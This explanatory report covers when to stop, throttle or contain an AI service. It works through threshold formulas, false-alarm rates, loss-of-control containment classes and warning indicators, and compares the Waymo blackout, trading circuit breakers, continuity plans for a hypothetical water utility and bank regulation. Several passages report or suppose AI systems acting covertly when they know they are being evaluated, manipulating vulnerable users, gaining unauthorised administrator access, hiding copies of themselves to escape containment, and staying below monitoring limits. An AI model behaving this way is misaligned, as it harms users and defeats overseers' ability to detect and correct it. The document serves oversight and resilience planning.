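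Keeping up manual skills also makes less sense when the manual method was poor. According to Budzyń and colleagues, about a quarter of doctors who perform colonoscopies fall short of the recommended detection rate. In the Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, screening with AI detected about 80% of cancers, compared with 74% for the standard method of having two radiologists read each scan. Without the AI, the programme would miss more cancers even if every radiologist kept their full skill. For jobs that nobody can do by hand in time, such as disconnecting a short circuit on a power line, the only useful fallback is another machine.

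Practising without AI can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The Swedish radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If a hospital switched off the AI for 1,000 patients so that its radiologists could practise, it would expect to miss one or two more cancers. To avoid this, the radiologists could practise on old scans, or read new scans unaided before the AI checks them.

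## When should a service be stopped, and when is it safer to keep it running?

Stopping an AI service makes sense if it prevents more harm, on average, than it causes. Whoever decides needs four estimates:

- *p*, the probability that the danger is real
- *H*, the harm it would cause if nobody acted
- *f*, the share of that harm that stopping would prevent
- *C*, the cost of stopping, including any harm from the switch to a fallback

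If the service keeps running, the expected loss is pH. If somebody stops it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − f)H, because society certainly pays the cost of stopping and may still suffer the harm that stopping cannot prevent. Stopping is therefore the better choice when:

p > C ÷ (f × H)

Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, stopping the service would prevent half of it, and stopping would cost $1 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 20%. If customers had prepared well enough to cut the cost to $0.1 billion, that threshold would fall to 2%. A warning with a 10% chance of being right would therefore justify a stop only if customers had prepared.

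The share of harm a shutdown would prevent matters just as much. If thieves already have the model's weights, closing the official service might prevent only 5% of the damage. If the shutdown cost $1 billion, the probability of danger needed to justify it would be 200%, so the provider should keep the service running even if the danger is certain.

A milder measure, such as throttling, may be better than either stopping the service or leaving it alone. If throttling prevents 30% of the damage and costs $0.05 billion, it is worth doing once the probability passes about 1.7%. A full stop would prevent another $2 billion of damage but cost an extra $0.95 billion, so it is worthwhile only above 47.5%. Between those two probabilities, the provider should throttle the service but keep it running.

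The provider could also wait for more information. Suppose an hour's investigation would settle whether the danger is real, but stopping an hour later would prevent only 40% of the damage instead of 50%. If stopping costs $1 billion, the provider should stop immediately only if the probability that the danger is real is above 50%. If stopping costs $100 million, that threshold falls to about 9%.

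### What does the formula leave out?

The formula puts deaths and lost business on the same scale. If officials value a life at $10 million, 100 deaths count the same as $1 billion in lost sales, which many people would reject. Officials can count lives separately, but they still have to count deaths from stopping the service as well as deaths from keeping it running, because patients may die if a hospital loses a service it relies on.

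Averages also hide whether people can repair the harm. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 billion, but a country could recover from the certain loss much more easily. A provider can restart a service that it stopped by mistake, but it may be unable to recall a model that has copied itself to other people's computers. When the worst outcome is permanent, it is reasonable to stop a service at a lower probability of harm than the formula suggests.

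The person deciding whether to stop a service seldom pays all the costs. Suppose a stop would cost the provider $200 million in revenue, and the provider would have to pay for only $500 million of the $10 billion in damage. Stopping would save it $250 million if the danger were real, so it would gain from stopping only if the probability of danger were above 80%, while society would gain above 20%. An official may be too willing to stop the service, because voters would blame the official for a disaster while the service's customers would pay for a needless stop.

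The probability is also usually a guess. If experts' estimates range from 1% to 30% and the threshold for stopping is 20%, operators cannot use the formula to decide. The formula is more useful before an incident, when a provider and its customers can estimate how much harm stopping would do and work out how much evidence they would want before doing it.

### How many false alarms are too many?

When real incidents are rare, most of the alerts from even a good alarm will be false. For example, a provider might have a real incident on one day in 1,000, and an alarm that catches 90% of real incidents and goes off by mistake on 1% of other days. Over 1,000 days, the alarm would produce an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so each alert would have about an 8% chance of being real.

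With the earlier figures, that is too low to justify a stop that costs $1 billion but high enough to justify one that costs $0.1 billion. Stopping the service at every alarm over the 1,000 days would prevent $4.5 billion of damage. The provider would spend $1.1 billion on these stops at $0.1 billion each, or $10.9 billion at $1 billion each.

This assumes that the tenth stop works as well as the first. After several false alarms, customers may keep a second provider running or find ways around the block, and staff may hesitate to stop the service. If stopping then prevented only 10% of the damage instead of 50%, even the cheap stops would cost more than they saved.

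If a second check by an independent reviewer confirmed 90% of real alarms and dismissed 90% of false ones, the probability that a confirmed alarm was real would rise to about 45%, enough to justify the $1 billion stop. The reviewer would need time, though, and would dismiss one real alarm in ten. A provider could throttle the service when the alarm is first raised and stop the service only if the reviewer confirms it.

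### Do leaders act sooner when stopping is cheaper?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) predicts that leaders will authorise drastic measures more readily if they expect society to cope with the consequences. Gruetzemacher considers only extreme cases of loss of control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. No response plan can help in the impossible cases, so governments have to prevent them. He divides the extremely costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones.

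An emergency is accidental if no AI system is trying to defeat its operators, as could happen if agents from several companies reacted to one another faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection between the agents should end the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. In an adversarial emergency, an AI system works against human control and adapts to what people do. He recommends escalating step by step, with more senior approval for each step, and keeping every measure in place until people have verified that the threat is over.

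| Class | What containment disrupts | Against an adversarial AI | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, checks by people |
| 1 | Wider computing and communications | Cutting networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
| 2 | Vital infrastructure, including power | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

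Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment when an incident's damage roughly reaches the damage the containment would do. This agrees with the threshold formula only if the danger is certain and containment would prevent all of it. If the probability is 20% and containment would prevent half the harm, the formula requires the harm to be ten times the damage from containment. He does want very high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 measure, but accepts that it may not come quickly.

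His claim about leaders is a prediction rather than a finding. The formula partly supports it, since a leader who faces a 10% risk should refuse a stop with a 20% threshold and accept one with a 2% threshold. The record of AI companies is also consistent with it, since Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica within days, when few other products relied on them. But leaders may care more about blame than about disruption, and if stopping a service seems to cause little disruption, they may do it too often. The prediction also doesn't apply to circuit breakers, which act without anyone's approval.

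If the prediction is right, backup power and stockpiles of food and medicine would reduce the danger from AI without changing the AI itself. Gruetzemacher considers these measures easier to achieve politically than slowing AI development. He adds that a believable threat of containment might deter an AI system from trying to take control. This claim is more speculative because it depends on how such a system would weigh its risks.

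A stop costs more the longer it lasts. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system could return as soon as people relax the measures, for example from copies it had hidden on ordinary devices. If a stop costs $0.1 billion a day and responders need ten days to remove every copy, the total is $1 billion and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2% to 20%. Officials who count only the first day's cost will underestimate how much evidence they need.

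### Can anyone see the danger in time?

Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework, but a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when the danger has exceeded it. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that experts disagreed about which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models that anyone can download and modify were even harder to monitor.

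Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A developer could notice alarming behaviour and not know when to call the government, and officials could be unsure how to respond to the call. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and countries and industries coordinate more closely. OpenAI now fills part of this gap internally with a one-hour limit for establishing that an alert is false. Reporting laws with deadlines of several days do little to help with an attack that ends before the report is due.

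*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not what people wanted, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour. The warning level depends on where these appear and how often.

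| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
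| 5 | Failed controls and corrections, with harm on a large scale |

If loss of control develops gradually, as the institute's working group expects, the levels would help a government decide how much to prepare. They are much less suitable for deciding when to stop a particular service, because Level 3 requires several incidents and by Level 4 somebody has already been harmed.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is also hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it measurably harmed another company and agents gained access they should not have had, which suggests Level 4. Officials who used the levels to decide when to act could spend the first hours arguing about which level applied.

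Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Their argument supports preparing for loss of control, but 5% is not a threshold for stopping a service. In the earlier example, where the harm was $10 billion, a 5% probability would justify a stop that cost $0.1 billion but not one that cost $1 billion. The worst case would do far more harm, so a far lower probability would justify the same stop.

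Some of the seven indicators are hard to observe because models behave differently when they recognise a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being evaluated. They also describe an experiment in which models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user.

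An AI agent's actions are easier to detect than its motives. OpenAI could see that its agents had gained administrator access without knowing whether they were scheming, yet it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The intrusion might have been avoided if a rule had kept evaluations stopped after any agent gained administrator rights without authorisation, until an independent team understood the cause.

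Such a rule would miss a model that did harm with permissions it already had. It might also come too late for a model that could copy itself within minutes of gaining access, so an incident that fast would need an automatic trigger.

### How did stopped robotaxis block an ambulance?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

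Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this check out of caution in its early days and that it had worked in smaller outages. During a power outage in December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks.

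In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that somebody had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases.

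*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. It also reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

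Requests for confirmation began to surge at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Most of the incident reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, though people may have been slow to report cars that had been stuck for some time. A company can stop new rides quickly, but it still has to get hundreds of cars off the road. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order.

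The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number is probably higher, because SFMTA staff had more urgent things to do than record incidents. But SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, so the city is careful about how much of the disruption it blames on Waymo.

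Waymo might have done better to withdraw all its cars before the surge. It had already started returning some to its depot at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power. It might also have done better to let the cars cross more junctions without contacting a remote worker. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars could often manage this, though Waymo does not say how many of those crossings involved a remote worker. It has since given its cars information about regional blackouts so that they send fewer requests, and set up an alert for sudden surges in requests.

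The case is a warning about one of Gruetzemacher's recommendations. He wants circuit breakers to disconnect the AI if the breakers themselves fail, and he includes mandatory human checks among the circuit breakers for accidental cases. Disconnection is usually a safe default for a model in a data centre, but a robotaxi also needs to move out of the way of traffic. A human check is a good safeguard for one car, but it can stop the whole fleet when hundreds of cars need it at the same time. A hospital or a power company could have the same problem if all its agents asked for approval at once.

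Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), thinks regulators should now require proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operators. San Francisco wants the companies to write emergency plans, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises.

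A stop can also be dangerous when the power stays on. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted on roads in Wuhan, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police suspected a system failure. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the failure triggered safety stops that stranded some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries.

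Two partial measures in November 2026 disrupted the service less. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order applied only to freeways, where a wrong move or sudden stop is most dangerous. The next day, Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm and then paused its Bay Area service. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that broke down.

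### What if a hospital or a cyber defender needs the service?

Stopping a chatbot can remove a defence. Suppose criminals are using a model to attack companies, and security teams are using the same model to find and repair the flaws. Stopping it might prevent 20% of the damage by slowing the criminals but add 30% by slowing the repairs. In the formula, *f* would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so no probability of harm could justify stopping the model.

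Whether *f* is negative depends mainly on who has an alternative. Criminals can move to a stolen or downloadable model without asking anyone, while a hospital may have to check contracts and data rules first. In June 2026, this was a serious objection to withdrawing Mythos 5 from the organisations that were using it to defend themselves.

For hospitals, it may be clearer to compare the deaths a halt would cause with the deaths it would prevent. If 200,000 patients were in hospitals that use an AI service to spot those who are getting worse, and a day without it raised each patient's risk of death by one in 10,000, a one-day halt would cause about 20 deaths. If the danger had a 1% chance of being real and stopping would prevent half the deaths, the danger would have to threaten more than 4,000 lives to justify the halt. These figures are invented because nobody has measured how many patients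 would die if a hospital lost only its AI.

Exempting hospitals from a shutdown would prevent most of that harm, and it is often the best option when other customers are misusing the service. It is a poor option if attackers can get into hospital accounts. If the model is giving dangerous advice, hospitals may need to lose access first, because a nurse who trusts a wrong answer could do more harm than one who has no answer.

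### How do trading halts work?

Stock exchanges have used preset triggers to halt trading for decades. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading pauses for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings a second pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The pauses give investors time to check the news and find money to buy. Everyone knows the rules beforehand, and no official has to decide during a panic whether to apply them.

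China introduced a tighter version on 4 January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares moved 5% in either direction, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

Both triggers of China's stock market circuit breaker went off on its first day. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 pm, and prices plunged again as soon as trading resumed. Caixin Global's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that on 7 January the market closed for the day after 13 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a statement in which the regulator's spokesman said the scheme was not the main cause of the slump, but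 that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one.

Analysts told Fortune that the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, compared with 13 in the United States. Investors who waited to see whether prices would recover risked being unable to sell until the next day. The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* (2016) explains that this gave them a reason to sell sooner. Economists call this a magnet effect, because prices move faster towards a threshold as they get closer to it.

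Investors had another reason to sell that week. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January, and Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2016) cites forecasts that they might sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Some later research on trading within each day also found no magnet effect. The case is therefore good evidence that a badly spaced scheme can fail to calm a panic, but weaker evidence that the scheme made the panic worse.

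### What would preset triggers look like for an AI service?

Loss of control has no single agreed measure like a share index, which an exchange can track every second. The nearest equivalents are counts of specific actions, such as unauthorised logins, attempts to reach the internet or blocked requests for dangerous information. A provider could respond more severely as these counts rise, but it would first have to learn what normal use looks like, because a limit that seems generous on an ordinary day might halt the service during a busy week.

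The Chinese case suggests spacing the steps far enough apart for the first one to work. If a provider throttles a service at 100 suspicious requests an hour and stops it at 110, the stop may come before anyone can tell whether throttling has helped. But an attack that grows tenfold within minutes would quickly pass even widely spaced thresholds, so some events, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, should lead straight to a stop.

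Customers who see that a provider is close to throttling might also rush to submit their work, which would increase the load and trigger throttling sooner (a magnet effect). An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, and an AI system that has learned how people monitor it might do the same. But if the rules were secret, hospitals couldn't prepare. A provider could reduce both problems by publishing what each step would mean for customers and keeping the exact detection limits private.

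Restarting an AI service is harder than restarting share trading. A trading halt ends after 15 minutes because investors mostly need time to think, and a second halt is available if they panic again. Time alone does not repair a faulty model or remove an intruder. An automatic stop for an AI service therefore needs both a trigger and a condition for restarting, such as a completed repair or confirmation that the alarm was false. A short time limit may still be sensible for minor measures, such as a cap on one customer, because it forces somebody to decide whether the measure is needed.

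China's regulator found out within four days that its thresholds were wrong, because the market hit them twice. A trigger for a rare AI incident might go untested for years. To test it sooner, the provider can replay records of past incidents and ordinary busy days to see when the trigger would have gone off. The provider can also run it for a few months without letting it stop the service, and count the false alarms before connecting it.

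## What continuity planning makes these measures workable?

An official can order an AI service to stop within hours, but its customers will cope only if they prepared months earlier. They need a continuity plan, which is a tested arrangement for keeping an essential function going while a system it relies on is unavailable. These plans reduce the harm a stop causes, so stopping becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

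To draw up a continuity plan, an organisation lists its essential functions, traces which of them depend on which AI service, sets the longest outage each function can tolerate, chooses a fallback, tests it, and defines the conditions for returning to the AI. For example, a hypothetical regional water utility supplies 300,000 people through 40 pumping stations. It uses one AI service, hosted on a vendor's computers, to decide when to run its pumps. It uses another, an assistant built on a large language model, to sort fault reports and find repair instructions for technicians.

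### A plan for the water utility

The utility first identifies what its customers need, then the software required to provide it. Its essential functions are treating water, pumping it and repairing faults, while billing can wait. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by ITPro, calls the assets and services a business must restore to keep operating its "minimum viable company". With AI, he says, these can include prompts, configuration data and the accounts that agents use. A backup model would be of little use to the utility without the assistant's instructions for ranking faults.

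Staff then trace how each function depends on AI. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to record every connection to their vital systems, including its owner, any outside supplier, the information it carries and emergency contacts. The utility also has to ask each vendor which AI model it uses and whose cloud the model runs on. Staff find that water treatment uses no AI, the maintenance vendor relies on a language model from a large provider, and the pump-scheduling vendor uses only its own software.

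*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), points out that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, while the companies that provide these increasingly rely on AI. If a water utility supplied cooling water to the data centre that ran its pump scheduler, a pumping failure could stop the scheduler and prolong the failure. The fallback for pumping therefore has to work without that data centre.

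Next, the utility sets a maximum tolerable outage, the longest time a function can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. Its most exposed tank holds 1.2 million litres of usable water. The homes it serves use 300,000 litres an hour at the morning peak, so pumping can stop for four hours at most. To leave a margin, the utility aims to have the fallback running within two hours. This limit applies to pumping, not to the AI. If the fallback works, the utility could manage without AI scheduling for months and pay more for electricity. If the AI saves $400,000 a year, a three-month halt would add about $100,000 to the bill.

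The utility also receives 120 fault reports a day. About ten are urgent, such as burst mains, and somebody must read those within an hour. The others can wait three days.

Most pumping stations have a simple controller that starts a pump when the tank is 40% full and stops it at 90%. The six newest stations, built after the AI was installed, have no such controller. If the AI stops, an extra operator has to run them from the control room day and night, which takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. Without the assistant, planners would also have to sort fault reports themselves. Each report would take them ten minutes, instead of the two they now spend checking the assistant's sorting. That would add 16 hours of work a day, or 14 shifts a week.

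| Function | What the AI does | Maximum tolerable outage | Fallback | Extra shifts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | Decides when pumps run | 4 hours | Controllers at 34 stations, an operator for the other six | 21 |
| Repairs | Sorts reports and finds instructions | 1 hour for urgent reports, 3 days for others | Planners read every report | 14 |

Five employees in other departments used to be operators or planners, and they practise often enough to keep up their skills. Between them they can fill 25 shifts a week. The utility tests its two fallbacks separately, and both work.

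It then holds a half-day exercise with both vendors. In the exercise, the provider of the language model suddenly withdraws it. The maintenance assistant fails, as expected. The pump-scheduling vendor admits that its service would fail too, because it recently began using the same model to write its schedules. Its contract did not require it to tell customers about the change. The plan had counted the same five people for both fallbacks, which together need 35 shifts a week, ten more than the reserve staff can fill.

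The utility could accept the shortage and delay less urgent repairs. If all ten missing shifts came out of maintenance, planners would read about 360 of the 840 reports that arrive each week, and many faults would soon wait longer than three days. The utility could instead train two more people, at perhaps $120,000 a year in wages, or install controllers at the six newest stations for a one-time cost of $90,000 ($15,000 each). The controllers would remove the need for the extra operator, leaving only 14 shifts to fill.

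Testing one service at a time would not have exposed this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies.

The utility also decides beforehand how to bring the AI back. The provider must explain what went wrong and what it has changed, and a named manager must approve the restart. The scheduler only gives advice for the first week, then regains control if none of its proposals would have let a tank run too low. Staff restart the assistant on a different day so they can tell which service caused any new trouble. If the utility disconnected its equipment from outside networks during the halt, then before reconnecting, staff should install the security updates its systems missed.

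### Which fallback suits which job?

| Fallback | Main advantage | What could defeat it | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Starts quickly | A flaw in both models, or a halt to everything the provider runs | Prompts tested on the older model |
| Second provider | Survives the first provider's failure | A shared cloud, or a rush of new customers | A contract, data approvals and reserved capacity |
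| Model run on site | Works without the internet | A fault that local staff cannot fix | Computers, updates and people who understand them |
| Conventional automation | Fast and predictable | Conditions that its rules do not cover | Old controllers with current settings |
| People | Can deal with surprises | Too few staff, or jobs that take less than a few seconds | Posts, practice and paper records |

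Conventional automation is the best choice for the pumps, because fixed rules can keep tanks full. It doesn't help with fault reports, which people write in their own words, so the utility must choose between another model and more staff to handle them.

Whether extra staff or an on-site server is cheaper depends on how long the utility expects to be without the assistant. Suppose a server that can run a smaller model costs $40,000 and lasts four years, or $10,000 a year. At $60,000 a year for each employee, 14 extra shifts a week cost about $3,200. Ignoring upkeep, the server pays for itself only if the utility loses the assistant for more than about three weeks a year. A server also makes sense if the utility cannot find the extra staff. Nobody outside the utility can withdraw a model that runs on site, so a halt elsewhere would not affect it. But if that model is dangerous, the utility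 has to notice and stop it.

A second provider gives less protection than customers might expect. If two providers are each down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, they will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both use, that overlap rises to more than nine hours.

### Should providers keep a safer model ready?

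Each customer can arrange its own fallback, but a provider could arrange much of it for all its customers at once. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to keep a weaker and more trustworthy model ready, much as hospitals must have backup power. The provider could then stop a dangerous model and keep serving its customers. For jobs where no AI was safe enough, the fallback would be a system without AI.

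Suppose a bank uses a provider's newest model to look for intruders in its network, and the provider learns that copies of the model are helping to plan an attack. The provider warns the bank and sends the bank's requests to an older model, using prompts that both companies have already tested. The older model will probably miss more intrusions, so the bank calls in human analysts. The provider also blocks suspicious requests more readily until it has repaired the newer model.

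Supporters of compulsory continuity planning argue that a provider would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may spend too little on being able to stop. They also hope that AI companies would agree more easily to a slowdown if pausing a model did not cut off their customers. That is more speculative, since companies have other reasons to keep racing, such as the fear of falling behind.

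A substitute model may have the same fault as the one it replaces, because models from one developer often have similar training and a technique that defeats one model's safeguards may work on another. If officials had applied the standard behind their June 2026 order to every model that could produce the same attack demonstration, some of the obvious substitutes would have gone offline too. A weaker model can also be less safe in ordinary use because it makes more mistakes. The provider has to test the substitute against the danger in question and on the job it will take over.

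If an older model runs on the same cloud as the model it replaces, an intruder who gets into the provider's accounts may be able to reach both. Keeping the substitute with a different cloud company would reduce this risk but cost more.

A surge of users could also overload the substitute. Suppose a provider has 1,000 servers. Its newest model runs on 950 of them and answers 9,500 requests a second. An older model, which needs less computing power, runs on the other 50. It receives 500 requests a second and could answer 1,000. If the provider stops the newest model, all 10,000 requests go to the older one, and nine out of ten fail.

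The provider can recover by loading the older model onto servers that the halt has left idle. Each server can answer 20 requests a second, so the provider needs 450 more. If it can load 45 a minute, it will meet the whole demand in ten minutes. This is an advantage over switching to a rival company, which would have no idle servers. The advantage disappears if investigators have to preserve the idle servers as evidence or suspect tampering. Even ten minutes may be too long for an emergency call centre, so the provider should serve its most urgent customers first.

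### What do financial regulators ask of banks?

Financial regulators have gone further than most in asking firms to plan for the loss of a supplier. In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published a draft that covered AI directly, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). Under the draft, the continuity plans of banks and other lenders would cover a model becoming unavailable, performing worse or failing, and would include fallbacks such as manual work, a substitute or a backup.

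The draft also recommended that contracts for outside models include continuity and exit arrangements, and that banks have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI, including a kill switch. Banks would list the dependencies between their models and consider the risk of relying on a few providers, whose updates might change how a model behaves. Such a list would have helped the invented water utility only if its vendor had disclosed the change of model.

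The central bank replaced the draft with final guidance on 3 December 2026. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that lenders must still be able to override or shut down AI models, but that the central bank set no uniform standard for kill switches and no deadline for implementation. Lenders can also relax their contract requirements when a supplier will not disclose enough about its model, though the lenders remain responsible for the results. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) adds that the guidance includes extra safeguards for AI that can act independently.

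The final guidance no longer counts simple rule-based systems as models. This could make it easier for a bank to keep a set of fixed rules as its fallback, although it must still manage the risks of any system important to its business. The flexibility suits small lenders, but without a deadline, a bank could put off preparing a fallback until after its provider's first long halt.

A sound plan can also fail because other banks have the same one. In September 2026 Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the central bank, warned that reliance on a small group of cloud, technology and AI providers could spread disruption between institutions, according to Business Standard's *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks* (2026). If 30 banks name the same company as their substitute, each plan may look adequate, but the company may be able to take on only three of the banks. No individual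 bank can notice this, but a regulator that collects the plans could.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding on banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology services in general, so a hosted AI model that supports an important function would normally fall under it. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and let the firm leave the supplier without disrupting its business. Firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. Supervisors select some firms that must also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years.

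For critical functions, the Act also requires contracts to cover notice and a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. These terms help when a bank changes suppliers over several months, but they would not have helped with the June 2026 order, because a contract cannot oblige a provider to disobey a government. A bank therefore needs both a plan for leaving its supplier permanently and a fallback that starts within its maximum tolerable outage.

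### How can an operator work cut off from outside networks?

Official advice for critical infrastructure covers a worse emergency than an AI halt. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the scenario behind CI Fortify, the programme that includes the isolation guidance. In that scenario, operators cannot trust their telephone networks, internet connections or suppliers, and attackers are already inside the operational technology. A utility that can run in those conditions should also manage without a hosted AI service.

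The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes physical separation from physical isolation. Separation means that vital systems share no active equipment, such as switches or computers, with other networks. Isolation means being able to disconnect those systems and keep operating. The Directorate considers separation a prerequisite for isolation, and accepts that building it takes time and money. Companies with scattered sites may have to keep using a telephone company's lines, and the Directorate recommends that they use strong encryption and plan for losing those lines.

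An isolated system can still send out data through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. The water utility could use one to send tank levels to its AI service, and an operator could read the service's advice on a separate screen. The AI could not send commands to the pumps. The Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, so the utility would need specialist help.

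The Directorate also expects operators to need the same suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders in a crisis, and advises them to check that their contracts promise priority. That promise means little if a firm with eight engineers has made it to 20 utilities, so operators should ask how many other customers have the same promise.

CI Fortify is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks companies will find it hard to ignore after an incident (*CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*). WaterISAC, the US water sector's security information group, encourages utilities to use the advice for planning and to keep a printed copy of their isolation plans (*CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*).

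A printed copy of the plan matters because staff may lose the systems they would use to read it or call each other. In November 2026, a day-long Microsoft outage affected millions of users. Within about a week, the United States also had a nationwide halt to flights and outages at banks. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence linking the incidents. A utility that kept its contact list only in Microsoft's online software might have struggled to call in its reserve staff during the Microsoft outage, even if its pumps were working.

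The Directorate recommends setting up emergency communication in advance with staff and with any suppliers the operator still needs. The water utility could give its reserve staff printed phone lists and put radios at its pumping stations. It could also tell them in advance to report to the nearest depot if they learn of an outage and cannot contact the control room within 30 minutes, which they can do even when every network is down. Staff should call back on a printed number before acting on an unexpected order, since an attacker could imitate a manager's voice.

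Providers need separate channels too. A status page is useless if it runs on the cloud that has failed. Hospitals and utilities need their own phone line so they do not wait on hold, as one San Francisco dispatcher did during the 2025 power cut.

### Who gets service back first?

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but officials drew up the list of those organisations during the halt. Other industries decide who gets priority in advance. In the United States, organisations can register important phone and data lines under the Telecommunications Service Priority programme, usually for a fee, and telephone companies must then repair those lines before others.

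A priority list can fail if it leaves out a supplier. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas power companies cut electricity to natural gas facilities because most of them were not on the lists of critical customers. Power stations then received less gas, which worsened the electricity shortage. An AI provider could make a similar mistake by protecting hospitals while cutting off the small software company whose product they use. To prevent this, the software company would have to mark the requests it sends on behalf of hospitals, and the provider would have to check that it did so honestly.

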